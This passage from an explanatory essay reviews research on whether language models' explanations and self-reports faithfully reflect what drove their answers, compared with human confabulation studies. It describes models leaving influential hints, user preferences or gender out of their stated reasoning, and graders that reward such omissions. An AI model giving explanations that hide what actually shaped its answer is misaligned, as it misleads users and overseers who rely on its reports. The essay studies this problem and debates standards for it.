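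The reasoning models did much better than the ordinary ones, but their rates varied too much from clue to clue to summarize in a single figure. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model that changed its answer gave the user's doubt as the reason. Some apparent omissions may be correct, because models switched answers 1–5% of the time due to randomness or small differences in the prompt, while the clues changed the reasoning models' answers about 10–30% of the time.

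Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models learn to leave clues out of their explanations because training rewards explanations that look good to a grader. When the researchers had GPT-4o grade pairs of explanations, it preferred the ones that left out the clue. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was standing in for the graders that developers use.

The rates also depend on what counts as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Reasoning that leaves out one cause may be right about the others, but it would still mislead a user who needed to know about the professor. Under the instructions in that study, the judge accepts a response that calls the professor's suggestion "important supporting evidence". Chua and Evans used a slightly stricter test, asking their judge whether the model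 suggested that it would otherwise have chosen differently.

The form of the clue matters in newer models too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. When the models followed a preference, they were less likely to say so in their reasoning if they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails, or if the clue came through a software tool instead of the user's message.

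These experiments resemble Maier's puzzle with the two cords, because a clue leads to an answer and the account of that answer may leave the clue out. But researchers can run a model again without the clue, which Maier could not do with the same person. The clue also remains in the model's input as it writes, so forgetting is a poor explanation for leaving it out. In other ways the test is harder for the model. Maier asked people how the idea had come to them, while in most hint experiments researchers only read the model's reasoning and never ask about the clue. A professor's opinion is also a weak argument in an exam, so a model that has learned to give good reasons may leave it out, much as Bortolotti's Swati gave a good reason instead of the cause.

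### Important facts that go unmentioned

A model's explanation can also leave out a fact in the question that affected its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, 30% of the time. The explanations often cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

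To look for such omissions more systematically, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the facts in each question and rewrite the question with one fact removed or changed. They collected 50 responses to each version and measured how much the answers changed. The table gives the correlation between these changes and how often the explanations implied that the fact had mattered.

| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
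|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

These scores are too uncertain to rank the models because there were only 30 questions of each type. GPT-4o scored 0.34, for example, but plausible values range from 0.05 to 0.65.

One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's choice of treatment more than any other fact in the question, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had much less effect. A doctor who read only the explanations would have had the wrong idea of what could change the recommendation.

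In another case, a rich man and a low-income man were helping at a bake sale, and the question was which was generally incompetent. The GPT models almost always said the description was too ambiguous to tell. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, the description was at least as ambiguous, but the models frequently picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. The mention of income had apparently made them more cautious. Matton and colleagues attribute this caution to safety training, which the models' explanations did not mention.

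### Volunteering a cause and confirming it when asked

A model or a person whose explanation leaves out a clue might still say that the clue mattered if asked about it. The website visitors who talked through a replay of their session failed to mention almost half of the elements they had looked at, but they might have recognised many of these if asked. However, a direct question can produce a false report because it suggests an influence to the person answering. Many of Nisbett and Wilson's students agreed that a power saw or a messy crib had influenced them when it hadn't.

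Cheah, Siegel and colleagues show in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026) that a model can learn to report whether a particular word changed its answer without learning to mention that word when it explains the answer. They added random words to questions and recorded which ones changed the answers of two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. They then trained each model to say yes or no when asked whether a word had changed its answer. On new questions, the correlation between these replies and the words' actual influence rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the models explained their answers, they often failed to name the words that had influenced those answers.

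In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned a word that had changed the answer, or left out a word that had not. This raised the influence-and-mention score to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The explanations became shorter, and the models were not simply copying more of the question to include the right word.

The researchers labelled which words mattered before the training and did not update the labels, so some of that improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting towards the old labels rather than from better reporting. Little of what the models learned carried over from one kind of edit to another. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.18 on hints about what a user or teacher believed, and Qwen showed no such transfer. For models trained on those hints, the paper gives the same two scores,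 0.66 and 0.61, for yes/no training and for reinforcement learning. This may be a copying error, so the random-word results are safer to rely on.

The results also do not establish introspective access, because a different model trained on the same examples might predict equally well which words change Llama's answers.

A harder direct question is what edit to the input would change the model's answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to classify short texts, such as film reviews, and then to make the smallest edit that would reverse their own classification. Success rates rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. However, success may show only that a model knows what the labels mean, since almost any reader would classify a short review differently if "wonderful" were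 replaced with "dreadful".

Asking for more explanation did not reliably help. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important but changed the models' answers less often. An explanation can therefore become more convincing to a human reader while becoming less accurate about what the model used.

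### Two inputs and one answer

The question "What did you focus on?" is simplest when there are only two things to choose from. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, a September 2026 study, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, and stated what they would have answered from each input alone. The researchers then gave the models each input alone and checked which reproduced the original answer.

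| What was enough to produce the answer | According to the models | When researchers removed an input |
|---|---|---|
| Only the plot summary | 49% | 26% |
| Only the poster | 8% | 17% |
| Either one | 29% | 20% |
| Neither one alone | 14% | 38% |

The models overestimated the summary's role and underestimated how often they needed both inputs. The scoring was strict, since adding a single genre to the list counted as a different answer. Asking for a self-report also changed some answers, but the researchers still found a gap after allowing for this.

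Another task presented the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture. For problems about the maximum flow through a network, the models said that both versions would lead them to the same answer in 88% of cases, but this was true in only 55%. They were right that the two versions contained the same information, but they apparently did not know that they read the two differently, which would have required self-knowledge.

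The researchers also gave models one input and asked what they would answer if they received the other. In the film task, the typical model predicted a different answer about 10% of the time, but its answer changed 70% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the models' overconfidence, because a model that has not seen the poster may expect its answer to change but still have no better guess than its current list of genres. The researchers also encouraged models to repeat their answers by telling them that repetition was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that remark for two models, predicted changes on films rose from 10% to 32%.

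A fairer test is to ask a model whether the available input was enough to settle the question. In the film task, the typical model's response was no for only 14% of the answers that later changed. When its response was no, the answer changed 78% of the time. The paper describes these warnings as highly precise, but on films they were only slightly better than random warnings, which would have been right about 70% of the time.

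The models did better with pictures from a car's six cameras. The researchers split the cameras into two sets, only one of which showed the evidence for the correct answer. When a model's report picked one set as enough on its own, it was the right set 97% of the time. When the removal test singled out one set, it was the right one 87% of the time. The test had only 55 questions, but it shows that a model's report can be a better guide to where the evidence is than the removal test. It does not show that the model could detect what it had used, because anyone who looked at the pictures could see which ones showed, say, the traffic light.

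### Explanations that help others predict a model

Even an incomplete explanation may be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models would then predict the first model's answer for another patient who differed in at most two features, with and without reading the explanation.

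Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations close a third of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. They could not have closed all of it, because models do not always answer the same question the same way. For one Qwen model, knowing its most likely answer to every question would have closed only 78% of the gap, while its explanations closed 36%.

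To test for self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 in place of GPT-5. The models' own explanations consistently closed more of the gap, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the borrowed explanations still provided roughly 90% of the benefit. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore available without access to the model being explained. The other models were not trying to guess its reasons, so they are a weaker observer baseline than the paid observers in the homes experiment. Using a near twin, as Song, Mahowald and Hu did, might remove the small remaining advantage.

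Despite the average gain, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue into the women.

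### People in a similar test

No study seems to have given people the same hint test as language models. The test would be hard to replicate exactly, because people who answer a question without the professor's opinion will remember the question when they see it again with the opinion attached. Researchers would have to compare groups, as Nisbett and Wilson did, or use many different questions to estimate each person's tendency to follow such opinions.

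The closest comparison tests whether people and models follow rules they state themselves. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) showed 173 people partly coloured line drawings and asked what colour each object was. They also asked how much of an object must be coloured before it counts as that colour. People who answered this question first said 60% on average, but they switched from calling objects "white" to naming the colour when about 33% was coloured. Those who answered it after seeing the drawings said 52% and switched at about 26%.

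According to the paper's subtitle, humans follow their introspective rules and models don't. That holds for people only if we replace their stated rules with thresholds inferred from their answers. People followed those thresholds more than 80% of the time, which shows that they were consistent, not that they knew their own rule. Judged by their stated rules, they were right only about 30% of the time when half of the object was coloured. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured, typically by 10% to 20%. Even an overestimate of 20 percentage points would not fully explain the difference between 60% and 33%.

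The researchers judged the models by their stated rules. At its worst, GPT-5-mini followed its rule about 40% of the time, so on the same scoring it did not clearly do worse than people. But people treated apples, blue strawberries and plain shapes alike, while the models broke their rules more often for objects with a familiar colour. Although GPT-5-mini could estimate fairly accurately how much of a drawing was coloured, it called a mostly white apple red after setting its own threshold at 50%.

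## Which human standard is fair for AI focus reports

Researchers have rarely given people and language models the same task and then asked both the same question about it. A human benchmark for focus reports therefore has to come from tasks that only resemble what an AI system does. The table pairs six human tasks with the closest kind of focus report.

| Human task | Human result | Closest AI focus report | Main mismatch |
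|---|---|---|---|
| Report a secretly swapped face, in Johansson and colleagues' experiment | 13% of swaps at once | Explaining an answer after the user misstates it | Rereading: the model can find its real answer in the conversation |
| Say where the pendulum idea came from, in Maier's puzzle | Just under a third mentioned the moving cord | Explaining an answer that a hint changed | Memory: the hint stays in the model's input |
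| Mark recent fixations, in Kok and colleagues' experiment | 26% overlap (chance 21%, ceiling 66%) | Listing the exact passages it used | Memory: people had to recall about ten positions |
| Say which parts of a web page they noticed | 55% of answers correct, 10% false alarms | Saying which parts of a document it took into account | Scoring: an eye tracker for people, removal tests for models |
| Say which attributes they ignored, in Balcombe and colleagues' experiment | "Ignored" attributes kept about 65% of their usual weight | Saying that part of the input made no difference | Scoring: people gave one answer for 12 choices, but a model usually explains one |
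| Rate how much each feature counted, in the experiments by Morris and colleagues | Correlations of 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57 | Rating how much each feature counted | Training: the best model scores came after practice with correct reports |

Most of these mismatches favour the model. It still has the whole input when it writes its report, so a human score lowered by forgetting is too easy a standard. Practice with correct reports also gives a model an advantage that the human participants never had. Differences in scoring can favour either side. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that accurate claims about machines depend on rigorous comparisons with people on the same task. Hardly any such comparisons exist for focus reports.

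Without human data, a judge can easily end up comparing the machine with an imaginary person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation", a word from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Cameron Buckner. Someone makes this mistake if they reject a model for missing one influence on its answer because they assume that people know their own reasons.

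A test also may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives IQ tests and medical licensing exams as examples, since a model may do well on them by memorising material or exploiting shortcuts. A model could likewise describe its choice of flat by repeating what people usually say about flats.

There are at least five ways to set a standard for focus reports. We could ask a system to match the average person, match people under good conditions, beat an informed outsider, be accurate enough for the purpose at hand, or make the mistakes we would expect from a simplified model of its own attention.

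### Matching people

The case for holding a model to the average person's accuracy is that a person would often do the job if the model didn't. Suppose a housing charity has volunteers rank applicants and explain each ranking. If a model's explanations are right as often as the volunteers', applicants who want to know what counted against them are no worse off when the charity switches to the model.

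The average person's score is a flawed standard because it includes human limits that don't apply to the model. If a model listed the passages it had used as inaccurately as people marked their fixations, its list would be almost useless, and poor memory would not explain the errors. The average also depends on the questions asked. The women who read the job applicant's file reported very accurately what influenced their ratings of her intelligence, but did very poorly when reporting what influenced how much they liked her.

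Comparing a model with people under good conditions avoids some of this unfairness. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what she does on a particular test. A participant who accepts a swapped photograph may know her own taste but trust the experimenter. To see her competence, we would warn her that questions were coming, leave the photographs and her choices on the table, and perhaps let her practise. These conditions are closer to a model's, since it usually has the materials in front of it already.

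However, it isn't clear where the help should stop. If we also give the participant a computer that counts her past choices, she can report her attribute weights very accurately, but only by working them out as a stranger would. The model must get the same allowances. GPT-4o may have scored badly on feature weights partly because nobody explained what a negative number meant, just as people may fail a test because they misunderstand the instructions.

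### Beating an informed outsider

The best argument for requiring a focus report to beat an informed outsider is that otherwise we could ask the outsider instead.

The requirement can overturn an impressive result. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity while it read them. They then showed the model some sorted sentences and asked it to sort new ones. The model did much better than chance, and they took this as a sign that it could monitor its own activity. But in one version of the task, a simple program given only the model's initial encoding of the words did at least as well.

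In another version, the sorting rule came from sentences about right and wrong, such as ones about telling a baby that you love her or that you hate her. A model could learn that rule from the sentences' meaning. When the researchers shuffled the labels before deriving the rule, so that it no longer followed the meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always naming the more common group.

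Plunkett and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own replies became better at it than other models were. This is evidence that a model can have information about itself that an outsider lacks, but a model could succeed by working out its reply and then describing it, without knowing why it would give that reply.

If a focus report must be more accurate than an outsider's account, true reports from systems that are easy to understand can fail. Suppose a shopping assistant always recommends the cheapest laptop and always says so. Its reports are true, but they fail because anyone who has seen ten recommendations could say the same. The requirement is sensible for a claim of introspective access, but it is a poor test of whether a report is good enough to use, since a customer has no reason to mind that an outsider could have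 given the same account.

### Starting from the use of the report

A customer or regulator may care only about what happens when someone relies on the report. In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a model to make 1,000 decisions, and the applicant's postcode changes 50 of them. The model's reports mention the postcode for 80% of those 50 decisions and 20% of the other 950, which gives 40 correct mentions and 190 false alarms.

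| Use of the reports (invented) | Result |
|---|---|
| The lender rechecks every decision whose report names the postcode | 230 rechecks find 40 of the 50 affected decisions |
| The lender assumes that the other decisions are fine | 10 affected decisions escape notice among 770 |
| An applicant offers a report that names the postcode as proof that it mattered | The report is right in 40 of 230 cases, or 17% |

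The reports would be very useful for choosing which decisions to recheck, but anyone who treated them as proof would usually be wrong. Both points hold however often loan officers notice the effect of a postcode. The best argument for setting the standard by how the reports are used is that the harm from a false report depends on what people do with it.

This standard can still do harm if it ignores what would replace the model. A regulator might require reports that catch 99% of the decisions affected by postcode. If no model can do that, the lender goes back to loan officers, who may catch 30%, and the rule leaves applicants worse off. Human accuracy therefore matters even here, because it shows what would happen without the model. Somebody also has to set the required accuracy, and a company that sells the model has an interest in setting it low.

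### Making the right kind of mistake

Two reporters can be equally accurate for different reasons, and their mistakes may help to tell them apart. If a system has something like the simplified model of attention that Graziano attributes to the brain, we might expect its reports to be roughly right but to leave out brief shifts and minor influences. If its attention moved to an unusual part of the input, its reports should usually follow. A system that relies on common sense would instead keep naming the parts that normally matter.

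To test this, a researcher could predict which reports a simplified attention model would get wrong, and then check whether the system's reports are wrong in the same cases. Some overlap will happen by chance, so the researcher needs to correct for it:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the system and the simplified model are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong in 68% of cases. If this actually happens in 90% of cases, the score is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A clearly lower score for a common-sense guesser would be evidence that the reports come from more than common sense.

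The strongest objection is that users do not want human-like mistakes. If someone asks which clause of a contract decided the answer, a wrong reply is no more useful to them because a person might have made the same mistake. Such errors are also weak evidence about the model's workings if it could have copied them from human writing. Graziano's theory is about the brain, so a researcher would first have to decide what counts as attention in a language model and which details a simplified account of it should leave out. This standard may help researchers find out where reports come from, but people shouldn't use it to decide whether to rely on them.

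### Three standards and the published scores

The scores for feature weights show how much the verdict on a model depends on the choice of human standard. The table compares GPT-4o's correlations, before and after practice with correct reports, with people's. The verdicts are only illustrative because the human and model scores measure somewhat different things.

| Compared with | GPT-4o before practice (0.54) | GPT-4o after practice (0.74) |
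|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes (0.80) | Fails | Narrowly fails |
| People choosing films (0.57) | Narrowly fails | Passes |
| An outsider who studied GPT-4o's choices (not measured) | Unknown | Unknown |

How the trained model compares with people depends on which human task we pick. Where it falls narrowly short, the difference may not be real, because the margins of error overlap. They run from 0.68 to 0.80 for the model and from 0.76 to 0.84 for people choosing homes. But people scored 0.86 in the second experiment on homes, and the model clearly falls short of that.

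The first two rows serve as the standard for both the average person and people under good conditions, because Morris and colleagues tested people only under fairly good conditions, telling them in advance to watch how they chose. People who choose a home without such help may score much lower on average. If so, GPT-4o might match the average person even before practice and still fall short of people under good conditions.

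The human observers' scores, about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, do not belong in the last row, because those observers had studied human choices and nobody has studied GPT-4o's choices in the same way. If those scores were used, the trained model would beat both, and the untrained one would beat only the film score. The original model scored 0.10, but its answers reflected only common sense, so beating it does not show that the fine-tuned model's reports were more accurate than an informed outsider's would be.

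Filling the gap would also require deciding how much help the outsider gets. A computer calculated the fitted weights from the choices, so an outsider who uses the same program on the same choices will score a perfect 1, and no self-report can score higher. Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition of introspection deals with this by limiting the outsider's computation. A fair test could let a second model read half of the choices, without running any statistics, and compare both models' reports with weights fitted to the other half.

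### The dispute over double standards

Philosophers have debated the broader question of whether we may demand more openness from machines than from people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues worry that critics hold automated decisions to an "unrealistically high standard", possibly because they overestimate how well people can explain themselves. The reasons a judge gives for a sentence do not describe the processes in her brain, and she may not know everything that swayed her.

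Zerilli and colleagues criticize, among others, a 2018 House of Lords committee report that called for a "full and satisfactory explanation" from any AI system whose decisions could substantially affect someone's life. They fear that such rules will keep powerful systems out of the fields that could gain the most from them, while people in those fields keep giving explanations that would not meet the same standard.

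They do support a right to an explanation. They want machines to give the everyday kind of explanation that people give one another, which mentions a few beliefs and aims. If Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, a description of her neurons would not help anyone who wondered why she stayed at home.

This argument does not excuse false focus reports. An everyday explanation such as "The postcode counted against you" can be false even if nobody mentions neurons or computer code. Zerilli and colleagues borrow their account of everyday explanation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who valued such explanations because they let us predict behaviour. By that measure, GPT-5.2's explanation in the swerving car dilemma was poor, because its stated principle would have led readers to the wrong prediction.

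In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises before opposing it. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that the AI systems should be more transparent is mistaken.

The experiments on self-reports support the first premise only for some questions. People choosing homes described well how much weight they gave each feature, while people asked about their eye movements did little better than guessing. The second premise looks weaker. If a hospital's doctors and its software explain their decisions equally badly, the hospital could reasonably try to improve both, or start with whichever is easier.

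Defenders of a double standard make a similar point about effort. Zerilli and colleagues agree that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible with reasonable effort. Engineers can redesign software far more easily than anyone can redesign a brain, so the reasonable level of transparency may be higher for software. Its designers are also responsible for how it works in a way that nobody is responsible for how a judge's brain works. And people have a right to privacy that protects them from some kinds of inspection and does not obviously extend to a lending program.

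They also point out that everyday explanations can leave out what matters. Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, the Boeing 737 Max's automatic stability system pushed the plane's nose down. In everyday terms, the system "believed" that the nose was too high. That explanation is true but incomplete, because investigators needed to know that the system depended heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. A focus report that named the sensor reading would have been accurate but would not have revealed the design fault.

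### "People confabulate too"

When a model misreports its reasons, people often make the simpler argument that its errors are acceptable because humans confabulate too. This argument works against a demand for perfect reports, which no human decision maker could meet, and against the idea that a single false report makes a system unfit for use.

Human confabulation excuses a model's false reports in general only if people confabulate about as often as the model does, they do so on comparable questions, and we are willing to accept their errors. The classic studies cannot establish how often people confabulate, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The mismatches in the table at the start of this section weaken the claim that the questions are comparable.

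The third claim is often false. A court that needs to know why an employer hired someone can look at who applied and who got the job instead of taking the employer's word. If we already refuse to rely on people's own accounts where mistakes have serious consequences, human confabulation is a reason to check a machine's account as well.

The excuse also covers fewer cases than it seems to. According to *People confabulate with high confidence*, people give confident but false accounts when their decisions rest on weak internal evidence, and in other experiments they have had reasonable access to what drove their decisions. A shopper with no preference between identical stockings fits this description. Qwen2.5 fits it less easily, because its explanation left out the word "greyish" even though adding that word had reversed its answer about the street scene. If people confabulate mostly when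 the evidence behind a decision is weak, human confabulation is a poor precedent for missing an influence that large.

### "A model trained on human text must confabulate"

The opposite argument also starts from the fact that people confabulate. On this view, language models must confabulate when they explain themselves, because they learn from human writing, which is full of confabulated reasons. Gemini's claim to have read an elephant poem aloud, an example from Comșa and Shanahan, is what such confabulation would look like.

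The word "must" is too strong, because human writing also contains accurate self-reports, such as the steps a pupil writes out for a sum or a cook's notes on what she changed in a recipe. Human writing also doesn't determine what a model can learn later. GPT-4o could not have read the random weights the researchers drew for Macbeth in any text, but its reports of them were fairly accurate after it was trained on Macbeth's choices. The source of that accuracy is a separate question.

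Comșa and Shanahan also looked for a self-report that a model could not copy from people. They chose sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. People have no such setting. When they asked an older Gemini model to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. They then told it that it did and asked whether the setting was high or low. With the temperature set to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 2, the model replied that its recent answers had been consistent and focused, so the setting was probably low. With the temperature at 1.5, it gave a garbled reply and again denied having the setting.

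A correct answer to a question with two options is weak evidence, and the model cited its own writing, which any reader could also have judged. But an answer based on relevant evidence is not a confabulation. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct estimate like this as a minimal case of introspection, though it would not meet stricter definitions.

A weaker version of the argument is reasonable. A model trained on millions of human explanations can produce a convincing one without any information about its own processing. Fluency and human-like detail are therefore very weak evidence that a focus report is true, and anyone relying on the report needs another reason to believe it.

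### Reasons to ask more of a machine

The case for holding machines to a stricter standard than people depends on differences in how much harm their errors do or how hard those errors are to avoid. A machine's errors can do more harm because many users may rely on the same model. Suppose three banks each decide an applicant's case by postcode. If each bank's loan officer fails to mention the postcode 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three omit it is less than 1%. If the banks all use one model that also omits it 20% of the time, and always in the same cases, the chance is 20%, and getting a second opinion from another of the banks doesn't help.

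Human errors can be related too. Participants and outsiders made the same mistake about bystanders in Latané and Darley's experiments, and three loan officers who share a false belief about what matters in lending may all leave out the same factor. An advantage of a shared model is that one careful audit can reveal an error that affects thousands of users, and one correction can fix it. Thorough testing before release is therefore more valuable and costs much less per user, but this doesn't determine what score the model should reach.

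Developers can also train a model to give better reports, as they did with GPT-4o. If a company could improve its product's focus reports cheaply and doesn't, "people are no better" is a weak defence. But nobody knows yet how well such training carries over to other tasks. Plunkett and colleagues tested it only on choices between options with listed features, and in Cheah and colleagues' experiments little of the improvement carried over to other kinds of edit. Training can also do harm if it rewards explanations that merely look good. Guidance might improve people's reports as well.

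#### Looking inside

Researchers can change a model's internal activity and see what happens, which they can't do to a shopper. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Activity linked to Texas appeared before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that activity with activity linked to California, the model answered "Sacramento". The labels "Texas" and "California" came from a second network that imitates Claude, so they may not describe Claude exactly, but Claude itself produced the changed answer.

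Checks like this take a lot of work for each question. A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, could reduce that work by translating a model's internal activity into English. One network generates a description of the activity, and another reconstructs the activity from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that produce close reconstructions. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

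Šekrst and Geld object that a description can lead to a close match without being true. A cloakroom ticket similarly picks out the right coat without describing it. Šekrst and Geld compare the problem to human introspection, where people's accounts of a process can differ from the process itself. An auditor who marked a focus report wrong because it disagreed with one of these descriptions would be checking one unverified account against another.

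The descriptions can still be useful clues. In one case, they suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the user's message implied it. This led researchers to training examples with translated prompts but untranslated responses, which confirmed that something had gone wrong.

Because models can be inspected, it is fair to ask developers for evidence that we could never ask of a person. Inspection is less help to users, who usually can't see inside a commercial model and have to rely on changing the input and running the model again.

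### Whether the tests are good enough

A strict standard is pointless if nobody can measure whether a report meets it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing faithfulness tests are not suitable for models' explanations of themselves. They make three complaints about tests that remove or change part of the input.

A model may give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer after an edit may be due to chance. It may also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. Removing information doesn't guarantee that the model stops using it, because it may infer the missing information from what it learned in training. Some models still identify a review's sentiment after researchers delete every word that expressed it. Edited text can also look so odd that a model refuses to answer.

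Researchers can address the first two problems with better experiments. They can run each version many times, as Matton and colleagues did with 50 responses to each question. They can also compare the effect of the edit they care about with that of a trivial one. Suppose deleting a clause from a contract changes the answer in 30% of runs, and deleting an irrelevant clause of the same length changes it in 12%. The difference of 18 percentage points is a better estimate of the clause's influence than 30%. Researchers can't make this correction if they run the model only once with the clause and once without it.

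The problem of stored knowledge is harder, but it does not make every result meaningless. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if a model says it relied on the angry words in a review but gives the same answer without them, the unchanged answer can count as evidence against the explanation. The evidence isn't decisive, since the model may have used the angry words when they were there and something else when they were gone. The same difficulty arises when two documents contain the same fact, and it makes some reports impossible to score.

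Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model's explanations reflect introspection, arguing that a model has no access to the process that produces its output. As a general claim, this goes further than the evidence, since nobody has established how Plunkett and colleagues' models came to report their random weights accurately.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether explanations help people make informed decisions and take effective action, as well as whether they are faithful. False reports remain a problem under this standard because, in their view, "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Their proposal therefore needs a working test of faithfulness, although they criticize the existing ones.

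For one use, an AI's explanation may not need to report its focus accurately. One proposal is for a medical system to present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. She can check each argument against the patient's symptoms, and a good argument remains good even if it played no part in the system's calculations. But she would be using the text as advice about the patient, not as a report of what the system focused on. If she wants to know whether a mistyped blood pressure affected the recommendation, she needs a true report, or she can correct the figure and run the system again.
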